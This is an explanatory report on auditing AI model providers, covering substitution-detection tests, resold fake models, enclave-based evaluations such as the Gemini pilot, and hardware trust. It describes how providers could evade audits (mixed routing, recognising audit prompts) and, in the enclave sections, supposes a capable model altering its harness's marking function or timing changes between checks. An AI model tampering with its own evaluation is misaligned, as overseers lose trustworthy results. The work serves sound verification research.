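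In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints, an endpoint being one model as one company serves it. Nine companies were offering four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 of the endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would account for less than one of the eleven. Some of the differences were large: Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that would alter answers. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper declares the interest.)

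### Small changes in precision and mixed routing

Cai and colleagues tried to defeat such tests and found that quantisation worked well. A type of classifier that can tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit copy. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with Llama 3 70B scoring 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit copy scoring 77.8%. The equality test detected 8-bit copies of the smaller models less than 20% of the time, far below the median Gao and colleagues reported across several kinds of change.

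The equality test did better for larger models, but not when Cai and colleagues had the simulated service send 20% of requests to the quantised copy and the rest to the real model. The test then raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest service. A dishonest company could also learn to recognise audits and send well-known benchmark questions and repeated prompts to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

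*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method that asks the service for only one answer per prompt, so there is less repetition to recognise. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the auditor draws about 100 answers to the same prompt from the reference model and ranks the service's answer among them by the probability that the reference model assigns to each. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly. The auditor therefore needs the reference model's probabilities as well as its answers.

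Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, have made the most progress on mixed routing. They ask a service for random digits or strings, a task at which each language model is bad in its own way. Some answers are giveaways, because the substitute often produces them and the advertised model almost never does. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the substitute, and a fraction *q* of its answers are giveaways, the probability of seeing at least one in *m* requests is

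1 − (1 − *εq*)ᵐ.

With *ε* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5, an auditor who sends thirty requests will detect the substitute 96% of the time. Halving *ε* roughly doubles the number of requests needed for the same detection rate. If the two models are so similar that no single response identifies which one produced it, the auditor has to look for a slight shift in the averages, and halving *ε* then quadruples the number of requests.

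They tested this on 17 models, simulating a dishonest service by mixing real answers from two models at a time. When 30% of requests went to the substitute model, 80 requests were enough to detect it 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. These results cover 218 of the 272 pairs. Substitution remained difficult to detect in the other 54, often because the two models were closely related. In a separate comparison on six models from one family, with 20% of requests diverted and 32 requests sent, the new method ranked the dishonest service as more suspicious than an honest one 99.5% of the time, compared with 63% for the rank-based test and 50% for guessing.

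Much smaller changes are detectable if the service also returns logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) fed three-token sequences to small open models and added up the differences in the scores. Running the same model under different loads never produced a total above 10.9. A single step of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) produced at least 471, and 8-bit quantisation at least 3,499.

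Pal and colleagues also propose a defence against companies that recognise audits. The user hides the three tokens at random positions in an encrypted prompt, which the service can process but not read. This requires public weights, a table of correct scores from a trusted party, and a form of encrypted computing that is still slow. A cryptographic proof of which model answered would give a firmer guarantee but require even more computation.

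### Substitution in commercial services

Many customers buy access to models through a gateway, a company that offers many developers' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent 55 questions five times each to the models on ten unnamed gateways. They had trained a classifier for each model on answers from the developer's own service. The classifier for GPT-5 recognised 97% of answers directly from OpenAI. It recognised the same share from one gateway, but only 48%, 35% and 13% from three others. If the classifier recognises genuine answers equally well everywhere, at most about 13% of the answers from the worst gateway came from GPT-5. However, Lin and colleagues could not see inside the gateways, and a gateway that shortened or rewrote prompts would also change the answers.

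Some services resell models in countries where the developers don't offer them, and don't document where their access comes from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these shadow APIs (an API is the interface through which programs use a model). They found 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed venues. If a service supplied a different model from the one it named, this would affect published results about the named model.

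The team examined 24 endpoints at three of the services using fingerprinting, which matches a service's answers to the most similar model in a database. Eleven of the 24 matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial on six endpoints whose models the team knew, fingerprinting missed 5% of substitutions and had a false-alarm rate of 3%, compared with 18.7% and 4.7% for the equality test. If fingerprinting was as accurate on the 24 endpoints, false alarms would account for at most about one of the eleven mismatches. It might have been less accurate, because the database may not contain the model that a service uses.

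At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only two to eight points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A model that small could hardly do so well. The equality test also flagged both endpoints, so they probably did differ from the official service, but the fingerprint may have been matched to the wrong substitute, or the services may have mixed several models.

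Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, had the correct fingerprint at all three services but answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the resellers were running the right weights at the wrong settings, which a hash of the weights would not have caught either.

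Many differences between services have innocent causes. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that serve the same open model, 14 of 15 pairs gave distinguishable answers. They attribute this to differences in numerical precision and in the software that runs on the chips. As tests become more sensitive, they will flag more companies that are honest but use different equipment. Auditors will have to decide how large a difference matters, because a false-alarm rate only limits alarms that arise by chance.

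### Closed models and the missing reference copy

All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. For an open model, the published weights can serve as one, and the public download of Llama 4 Maverick would have let LMArena run such a test on Meta's customised entry. For resold access to GPT-5, the reference is OpenAI's own service. But outsiders don't have GPT-5's weights, so they have no reference for testing whether OpenAI's service itself runs the model that the company evaluated. Epoch AI had the same problem with o3, because it had no answers from the December preview to compare with those of the released model.

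Outsiders can more easily show that a service has changed, because they can compare its answers with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints over more than four months. They recorded the log probabilities of the leading candidates for the first token of each reply, which measure how likely each candidate was. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 were in open models and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. To avoid false alarms, they set a high threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation. No company has confirmed a change. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspicions, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

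At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks of this kind cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the equality test. In trials on small open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, it cannot tell a new model from new server software, and only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway, return the log probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It searches for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost tied, so that even a slight change in the model shifts which one appears. This costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

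Tracking could also link a closed product to its evaluation if it started early enough. An outside evaluator with access before release could save the model's answers to a set of secret prompts, publish a commitment to them, and send the same prompts again once the model is on sale. A close match would be good evidence that customers receive the model the evaluator tested. The developer would need to explain a mismatch, though the cause might only be a change of servers. The evaluator would still depend on the developer to have supplied the right model for testing, unless an enclave had hashed the weights during the test.

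## Prototypes and pilots of evaluation inside attested hardware

An enclave can hash a model's weights while it tests them, but first the developer has to load the weights and the evaluator has to supply the questions. The developer may refuse because the weights are valuable to anyone who copies them, and the evaluator may refuse because a developer that receives the questions might train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) introduces the term "mutual privacy problem" for when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

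Evaluators currently usually send their questions to the developer's ordinary service, where the developer could read them, and rely on a contract or a promise to keep no logs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. Four trials between 2024 and 2026 explored enclaves as an alternative to both arrangements. Most of this work has aimed to keep each party's secrets from the other, which is a different task from proving to third parties how a test went.

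### One evaluation from launch to shutdown

Schnabl and colleagues published pseudocode for running an evaluation inside an enclave, and Trask, Messing and colleagues described how two organisations can approve each other's code. The procedure below combines the two.

1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a rented server, and pays for it. This gives that party a single privilege, the power to switch the enclave off.
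2. The hardware measures each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will manage the test.
3. The enclave generates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a report that contains the public key *E*, the measurements *M* and a nonce *n* from the party that asked for the report:

   Signₖ(*E* ‖ *M* ‖ *n*),

   where *k* is the private key inside the chip.
4. The developer and the evaluator each request such a report, check the signature and the nonce, and compare *M* with the value they expect.
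5. Each party creates a secret key that only the enclave can recover, by means of *E*, and encrypts its files with it. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the harness.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and sends its approval. The enclave runs nothing until it has both.
7. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment that keeps the uploaded code from interfering with the enclave's own records.
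8. The hardware signs a record that ties the hashes of the weights, harness and questions to the result. The enclave sends the result to whichever party the two agreed on beforehand.
9. The enclave shuts down and destroys the key that encrypted its memory, so anything left behind is unreadable.

The report has to contain *E* because otherwise a dishonest operator could show both parties a genuine report from an enclave but give them its own public key. The parties would find nothing wrong with the report and would encrypt their secrets with the operator's key.

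Nobody can tell from a hash what a program does, so Trask, Messing and colleagues want the software to be open source and reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. One outsider who gets a different hash can expose a substitution. The chip's firmware is an exception because its makers keep the source closed, but every customer gets the same firmware, so a cloud operator cannot use it to target one evaluator.

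The software must also leave out some ordinary features, such as remote login, which would let an administrator change the program after the hardware had measured it. A measurement taken at loading would not reflect a later change. Trask, Messing and colleagues hope that a future enclave would halt at once if a very capable model tampered with its own harness, because the hash would no longer match. That would work only if the enclave kept measuring itself while it ran.

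Approval is the hardest step to design. It is easy when both sides can read the code. For example, two millionaires can use an enclave to learn who is richer without revealing their balances, because both can read the few lines that compare the numbers. But an AI developer regards the code that runs its model as a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide its methods too. *Double Blind Evals* lets each side black out sensitive passages. A program called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can reach the network, so the evaluator can approve the developer's hidden code knowing that it cannot send the questions out.

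This rule protects the questions but does not make the test fair. Arithmetic on arrays is enough to build any neural network, so the hidden passages could include a second model that recognises safety tests and refuses to answer them.

In the pseudocode by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave signs the hashes of the model and the test but publishes the score separately, although their text says the signature covers the score too. The omission is probably a mistake, like a nearby line that recovers the wrong party's key. But if software followed the pseudocode exactly, anyone could attach a different score to the signed record. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that the pseudocode also omits protection against reused reports, so an implementer would have to add the nonce.

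### GPT-2 and five rows of biology questions

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes it as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation, more than a test of the hardware. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential tests. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU.

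Each organisation first shared a mock version of its asset, with invented contents in the right format. A researcher used the mocks to write the test, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then fetched the real files, ran the test, sent the researcher the results and shut down. With everybody on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The automated steps took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the other 96% of the time preparing, reading and approving.

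The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which Anthropic would probably not allow for its own models. Participants also complained of too much technical detail and wanted something like the lock icon browsers show for secure websites. OpenMined later acknowledged in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial missed its central goal because neither side had a real secret to protect.

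### Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave

In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype of their protocol and measured its cost. They chose AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's enclave technology, because it offers only features that most enclaves share. This choice meant running the model on a CPU instead of a GPU. To fit Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into the available memory, they rounded its weights to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU; XSum, which tests summarising; and ToxicChat, which tests whether a model gives toxic replies.

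| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Processor without enclave, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU without enclave, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Running the prototype in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as GPU inference ($5.80 against $0.12), according to the paper's table. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction and conclusion is the ratio for the processor without an enclave.

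The enclave caused only a small part of this. It slowed the processor by about 10% and roughly doubled the cost, because it needed a larger rented machine. The lack of a GPU accounts for the rest. The enclave does not seem to have affected accuracy. The 1.2-point gap is well within chance variation on 500 questions, and the GPU's higher score reflects its 16-bit weights and a different input length limit. Toxic replies were about equally rare in all three set-ups, at 2.0% to 2.6%.

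The prototype was still too slow for many modern tests. A model that wrote 100,000 tokens on one hard problem would need about 15 hours in this enclave, compared with about eight minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, which now looks pessimistic. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes a system that runs a Llama model of the same size in an enclave spanning an Intel processor and an H100. Its trust checks add a single-digit percentage to the GPU's computing time, not counting any overhead from the hardware's encryption.

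Schnabl and colleagues also point out a conflict between making an audit easier to trust and keeping its contents secret. Anyone who used the prototype had to trust Amazon, which supplied the enclave technology. An auditor could repeat the same audit in an Intel enclave and an AMD one, so readers could rely on whichever signature they trusted. But each extra enclave would hold another copy of the model weights and questions, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

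### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and unreleased prompts

The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in summer 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context. The enclave covered an Intel processor and a single H100 in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's software PySyft handled the uploads and approvals.

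According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses to AVERI's prompts. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report that was mostly qualitative, with some small-scale figures. Google and its partners published the method but no score. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free model access from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

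Trask, Messing and colleagues report that the pilot fell short of their design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code that it could neither read nor check against the list of permitted functions. The model server exchanged data with other programs through local connections that bypass the network, but AVERI could not confirm from the code that data had no other way out. To that extent, AVERI still relied on Google's good faith, as it would have with a promise to keep no logs.

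AVERI could not fully check the operating system either. Google publishes the source and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process, but private signing keys go into each build, so nobody without the keys can compile the source and get the same hash. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, whereas in the original design each participant verifies the evidence for itself.

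Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Enclaves normally protect a customer from a cloud provider, on the assumption that the provider and the chip's maker won't collude. In this pilot, the cloud provider was also the party that was not supposed to see the questions. Intel and NVIDIA had built the encryption into the chips, so Google could not simply read the enclave's memory. But it could have attempted physical attacks, because the machine was in its own building.

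Even the description of the pilot's hardware lets readers put a rough upper limit on the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, because a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most about 80 billion parameters at one byte each. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) note in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the size of a model's weights can itself be highly sensitive.

The partners call the pilot the world's first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, but the term is open to dispute. The pilot was blind only in the sense that neither side could see the other's files. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who receives the treatment, whereas AVERI knew which model it was testing and Google knew that its model was about to be tested. A developer that knows a test is coming can supply a version prepared for it, as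 Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) have that sense in mind in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* when they compare the model to a student who must not see the exam questions in advance. Their unqualified statement that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is stronger than the technical report can support, because AVERI could not inspect some of the code. Messing is also an author of that report. The claim to be first is better supported, since the 2024 trial used public files.

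### Recording what happens inside a model

All these evaluators had black-box access, meaning that they judged a model by its answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines white-box access as also letting an evaluator examine the model's weights, architecture and activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). Developers rarely grant white-box access, but Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that evaluators need it to uncover risks that a model's answers do not reveal.

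*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a compromise in which the model stays in an enclave, a standard interface lets the evaluator record activations without seeing the weights, and a controlled exit limits how much data can leave. Different arrangements of the machines would spread trust differently between the parties. The paper rates the enclave technology as ready for production, but the interface is only a design so far.

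Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tested a similar idea in 2026 on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. It ran the model on eight H200 GPUs, the H100's successors with more memory, and recorded activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma of Tinfoil, which provided the enclaves, report that enclave mode added 33–38% to the running time. The increase for GLM-5.1 was 33.4% in their detailed figures, so the upper end of the range appears to come from another model, which they do not name. The times below seem to be for that model.

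| Set-up | Enclave mode off | Enclave mode on | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Replay switched off, no recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Replay switched off, activations recorded | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

To produce one token, the main processor has to send the GPU hundreds of instructions. Software normally saves this sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. In enclave mode the GPU computes at nearly full speed, but the chips have to encrypt everything that passes between it and the processor, so sending fewer messages reduces delay. The recording tool has to run its own code after each layer of the model, which is impossible during a replay. It therefore turns replay off, and each instruction has to cross the encrypted link separately.

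Most of the slowdown comes from recording activations, which made the run about three and a half times slower even without an enclave. Enclave mode then added 38% to that. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off replay only for the layers that the evaluator wants to examine, which should reduce both delays.

Enclave mode adds less overhead without recording, but the overhead varies more than the accounts of the pilots suggest. Trask, Messing and colleagues put it below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than a measurement from the pilot. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a study of the H100's generation, reports less than 7% for most queries and almost none for large models and long texts. The overhead for GLM-5.1 in normal operation was 6.7%.

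The newer Blackwell generation may do worse. Before taking its own measurements, Tinfoil (2026) found no public ones for Blackwell, only NVIDIA's assurance of "nearly identical throughput". Phala, another company that sells enclave services, measured losses of 13–22% on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, and up to 25% for models that use only some of their weights for each token. The GPUs have sped up much more than the encrypted link, so the link takes a larger share of the time. Phala also needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model on hardware that could move the data in under a minute. Loading time matters because each evaluation starts in a new enclave.

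A 25% loss of speed makes a test take a third longer. That is a serious expense for a company serving millions of customers, but it would rarely be a good reason to skip an evaluation.

### Secrecy for two parties and proof for everyone else

The Gemini pilot gave AVERI good but incomplete grounds to believe that its prompts had stayed secret. Outsiders learned only how the evaluation had worked. They had no score to check, and the technical report does not include a hash of the weights, the number of prompts or a signed record. The pilot therefore did not make any public claim about Gemini verifiable, but this is not a failing, because Google and its partners had set out to demonstrate secrecy.

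Outsiders would have needed further evidence to trust a published score. AVERI's staff marked the responses after decrypting them outside the enclave, so a hardware signature could have covered the responses but not the marks. Outsiders would have had to trust AVERI's marking, which is easier than trusting Google to mark its own model. They would also have needed some assurance that the model in the enclave had the same weights as the one customers use. To test this, AVERI could have applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's two-sample test to answers from the enclave and from Google's commercial service.

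Schnabl and colleagues designed their system so that outsiders could verify its results. The enclave calculates the score, and anyone can rebuild its software to check the published hashes. TikTok has a similar aim for ManaTEE, its open-source framework for running evaluations in enclaves. It is meant to prove to regulators that a company used the agreed script, did not change the model during the test and reported the result honestly. None of the four trials combined this kind of public proof with real secrets on both sides.

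They could be combined, though some evidence would have to be released later. The evaluator could publish the score and the signed record at once, with a commitment to the prompts. MLCommons rotates AILuminate's prompts, so it could release each set after retiring it. Outsiders could then check the prompts against the commitment and, if the evaluator also kept the responses, grade those responses again. The developer's inference code would probably remain secret for longer, so outsiders would have to trust the evaluator's claim that it had examined as much of the code as it could.

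Another way to protect both sides is to have a trusted institution run the test. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme that tests AI models on undisclosed data in an isolated environment, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. Developers submit models, data owners submit questions, and the agency promises that nobody will train a model on the questions. This arrangement needs no attestation as long as everyone trusts the agency. A company that won't let its weights leave its own servers may still prefer an enclave.

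### Legal agreements and code review

According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the main obstacle to such evaluations is now the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code, not the speed of the hardware. The published evidence for this is thin, although it all points the same way. Their 2026 report doesn't give the number of hours this work took. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues listed the time each party needed to gather approvals as one of their measures, but the only duration they reported was that of the 28-minute call, which dealt with five rows of data and a public model whose code anyone could read. An evaluation involving two legal departments and secret code would surely take much longer.

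Some of this work could carry over from one evaluation to the next. If the parties agreed on a standard enclave and harness, reviewers would have to read only the parts that had changed, and lawyers could reuse the contract. Trask, Messing and colleagues have adopted the lock icon as a long-term goal. But the icon works in browsers because browser makers maintain lists of the organisations whose certificates they accept. Evaluators and developers would need a comparable list of approved harnesses and someone to decide what goes on it.

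Larger models will also require more engineering. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU and GLM-5.1 on eight, but the largest models need many servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues plan to move next to a cluster with encrypted connections between its machines. After the first trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how a model works, so encryption may not be enough.

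*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise identifies a gap between what secure auditing infrastructure is possible and what organisations have put in place. New laws may give developers a reason to close it. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits, according to MINT Research. AVERI's Carly Tryens argues that such rules require audits to be secure and private but offer little guidance on how to do this.

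## Trusting the hardware when the developer controls it

Chip makers designed data-centre enclaves to protect customers from cloud companies, which normally have little reason to cheat. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested third party, because a company caught tampering with its machines would lose its reputation. But an AI developer that tests its own model on its own machines has an interest in the score. It also employs the administrators and can open the machines at any time.

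### Four kinds of attacker

*Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, distinguishes four kinds of attacker. The table applies these categories to an evaluation.

| Attacker | In a rented cloud | In a developer's own data centre | Do chip makers aim to stop this attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | A stranger | Usually nobody | Yes, with gaps |
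| Administrator | A rogue employee of the cloud company | The developer's staff, on instructions | Yes |
| Someone with physical access | The cloud company's technicians | The developer's staff, on instructions | No |
| Chip maker or one of its suppliers | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | The same companies, or the developer itself if it designs its own chips | No |

In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could defeat current Intel and AMD enclaves and NVIDIA's GPU attestation, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel and AMD both replied that such attacks fall outside what their products protect against. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation report to understand how the machine that produced it is physically protected.

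The developer may not need to tamper with the machine that the auditor knows about. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that an attestation report identifies the processor model and the software but not the location. Anyone who has extracted the signing key from one genuine chip can therefore sign reports for software that runs outside any enclave. Compromising one other machine would be enough to deceive the auditor, unless the auditor has recorded in advance which chips it will accept.

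How much the developer's control of the hardware matters depends on the kind of false claim the auditor is worried about. Nobody has alleged physical tampering in the disputes over o3, Llama 4 Maverick or the Navier–Stokes result. An enclave in Meta's own data centre would have shown which version of Maverick earned the rating, and Meta could have hidden this only through deliberate fraud, with the help of technicians who might disclose it. ANSSI regards enclaves as a useful extra layer of defence, but says they are not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted attacks. An auditor should expect such attacks if a company's permission to release a model worth billions depends on its score.

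Research on attesting AI systems generally adopts the chip makers' assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a way to attest to properties of large models, excludes physical attacks, including swapped GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that enclaves on AI chips need more research and development before regulators or treaty bodies can use them. The proposal for deep external evaluations rated the same technology ready for production. Both assessments can be correct, because technology that is ready for customers who trust the site housing the chips can still be unready for inspectors who don't trust it.

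### Everyone behind a signed report

In April 2025 the security firm CENSUS reviewed attestation on Google Cloud machines that combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100, the same combination as in the later Gemini pilot. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that the basic mechanism generally worked as intended. But the review, together with other studies, shows how many parties an auditor has to trust:

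- The chip maker. Intel can derive the private key that certifies each chip's signing key, so it could re-sign an altered report without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS considers this unlikely.
- Whoever writes the firmware. Google lets customers confirm that the first program to start in the enclave is one it has signed, but doesn't publish the source code. CENSUS rebuilt the Intel component that signs reports and got the expected hash, but Intel offered no way to do the same for the module that isolates enclaves from the rest of the machine.
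- Whoever supplies the GPU driver. The GPU's report covers its firmware but not the driver that loads that firmware, so the auditor needs separate evidence from the main processor that the driver is genuine.
- The verification service. Intel offers a service that checks a report and returns a signed verdict. An auditor who doesn't compare this verdict with the original report is trusting the service instead of the hardware, and CENSUS found a bug in the process during its tests. Auditors can avoid the service by checking the certificates and measurements themselves, which takes more work.
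- The source of the reference values. *SoK* (2025), a study of enclaves in public clouds, found that customers of Microsoft's Azure could check the firmware's measurement only against a value that Microsoft provided.
- Whoever controls the building.

In the Gemini pilot, Google filled four of these six roles at least in part, and Intel and NVIDIA filled the rest.

### What reviewers found in WhatsApp's enclaves

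Meta's WhatsApp uses AI to summarise users' encrypted messages. Meta runs the machines, and the enclaves are supposed to prevent it from reading the messages, so the arrangement is much like a developer hosting its own evaluation. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch, and its report is dated August 2025. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes 28 issues, eight of high severity. The last column below adds how a similar fault could affect an evaluation.

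| Fault | What it allowed | Meta's fix | Possible effect on an evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider could add code while the report still looked valid | Strict limits on what the settings may contain | A settings file gives the model extra attempts |
| The measurement left out data describing the machine's hardware | The host could give fake devices access to protected memory | The startup program verifies this data, so tampering changes the measurement | The host reads the questions or alters the answers |
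| The app believed the firmware's own statement of its patch level | Old firmware with known flaws could pass as current | The app reads the level from AMD's signed certificate and sets a minimum | The developer uses a chip with a flaw it can exploit |
| Reports contained no fresh value from the user's device | An attacker who broke into one enclave once could keep reusing its report | Every report includes a random value from the connection | An old report accompanies a new run |

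Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It left eight minor ones unresolved and gave its reasons for each. Trail of Bits says the issues were mistakes in how Meta had built and deployed the system, rather than fundamental flaws in enclaves, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Deliberately feeding the system bad inputs would have exposed many of the issues.

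That is encouraging for companies that want their enclaves to work, as Meta evidently did. But a developer that wanted to cheat could leave such a fault in place and later call it an oversight. The auditor should therefore choose the reviewer and repeat the review whenever the software changes.

Stale reports also occur outside WhatsApp. *SoK* found that confidential virtual machines on Azure requested the hardware's report once, while loading, and then returned a stored copy. Customers could add a fresh value to the token from Microsoft's verification service, but not to the report itself.

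ANSSI's criticisms are broader. As of October 2025, no enclave technology for running code remotely had passed evaluation under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying security products, and the scheme had no profile for this use. ANSSI also says that no cloud company let customers attest every step from startup to the running application on a confidential virtual machine, the type of enclave used in the Gemini pilot.

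Customers can already close that gap on a physical machine they control, although it takes expert engineering. If the developer rents from an independent cloud, the developer cannot touch the hardware, but nobody outside the cloud company can check the whole startup. The auditor can check it if the developer uses its own machine, but must then worry that the developer has tampered with the hardware.

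### Changes after the software has loaded

An ordinary enclave measures software only as it loads, so it would not halt if a model later tampered with its harness. Trask and colleagues hope a future enclave might halt in that case.

Suppose the harness loads at 9:00 with the hash *h*. At 9:30 the model writes to the harness's memory and changes the function that marks its answers. The stored measurement is still *h*. If the auditor sends a new nonce at 10:00, the hardware signs a report that contains the new nonce and the old *h*, and the auditor accepts it. The machine keeps running because nothing has hashed the altered code or compared it with the original. ANSSI adds that software can be added to an enclave after startup, in new areas of memory that the report doesn't cover at all.

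A monitor that keeps checking the software during the run would have to be out of the model's reach and able to stop the machine. *PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) prototypes such a monitor on AMD's enclaves. The monitor runs at a higher privilege level than the enclave's operating system, so a compromised operating system cannot alter it. Before the system lets a file run as a program, the monitor hashes the file, compares the hash with an approved list, and allows or refuses execution. It also keeps a log that an outside verifier can check.

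The prototype requires a modified operating system, a trusted party to approve the list and some extra computing time, which Mao and Chang consider acceptable. It also covers only executable files. Many harnesses are Python scripts, which an approved program reads as text, so the monitor might not detect a change to the script. It would not detect a change to the results file either.

*PDRIMA* (2025) describes a system for ARM chips that rehashes software at set intervals and can block an operation or raise an alarm if the hash has changed. It covers only the parts of a program that should stay the same. A model could also make a change and undo it between checks. With a check every ten minutes, a change that lasted one minute at a random time would have a 10% chance of being caught, and a model that could predict the checks could avoid them.

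It is probably simpler to run the model and the harness in separate enclaves, so that the model can't access the harness's memory. The auditor could still use repeated checks as a backup.

### Neutral hosts

ANSSI advises customers who think a cloud company might be hostile to choose a provider they trust or to use their own hardware in a controlled place. If an auditor used its own hardware, the developer would have to put its weights on machines that the auditor can physically access. A neutral host would keep physical access away from both sides, but the developer would have to send encrypted weights outside its own buildings and adapt its software to unfamiliar machines. The host would also need to have no stake in the result, so Google's cloud could not host an evaluation of Gemini.

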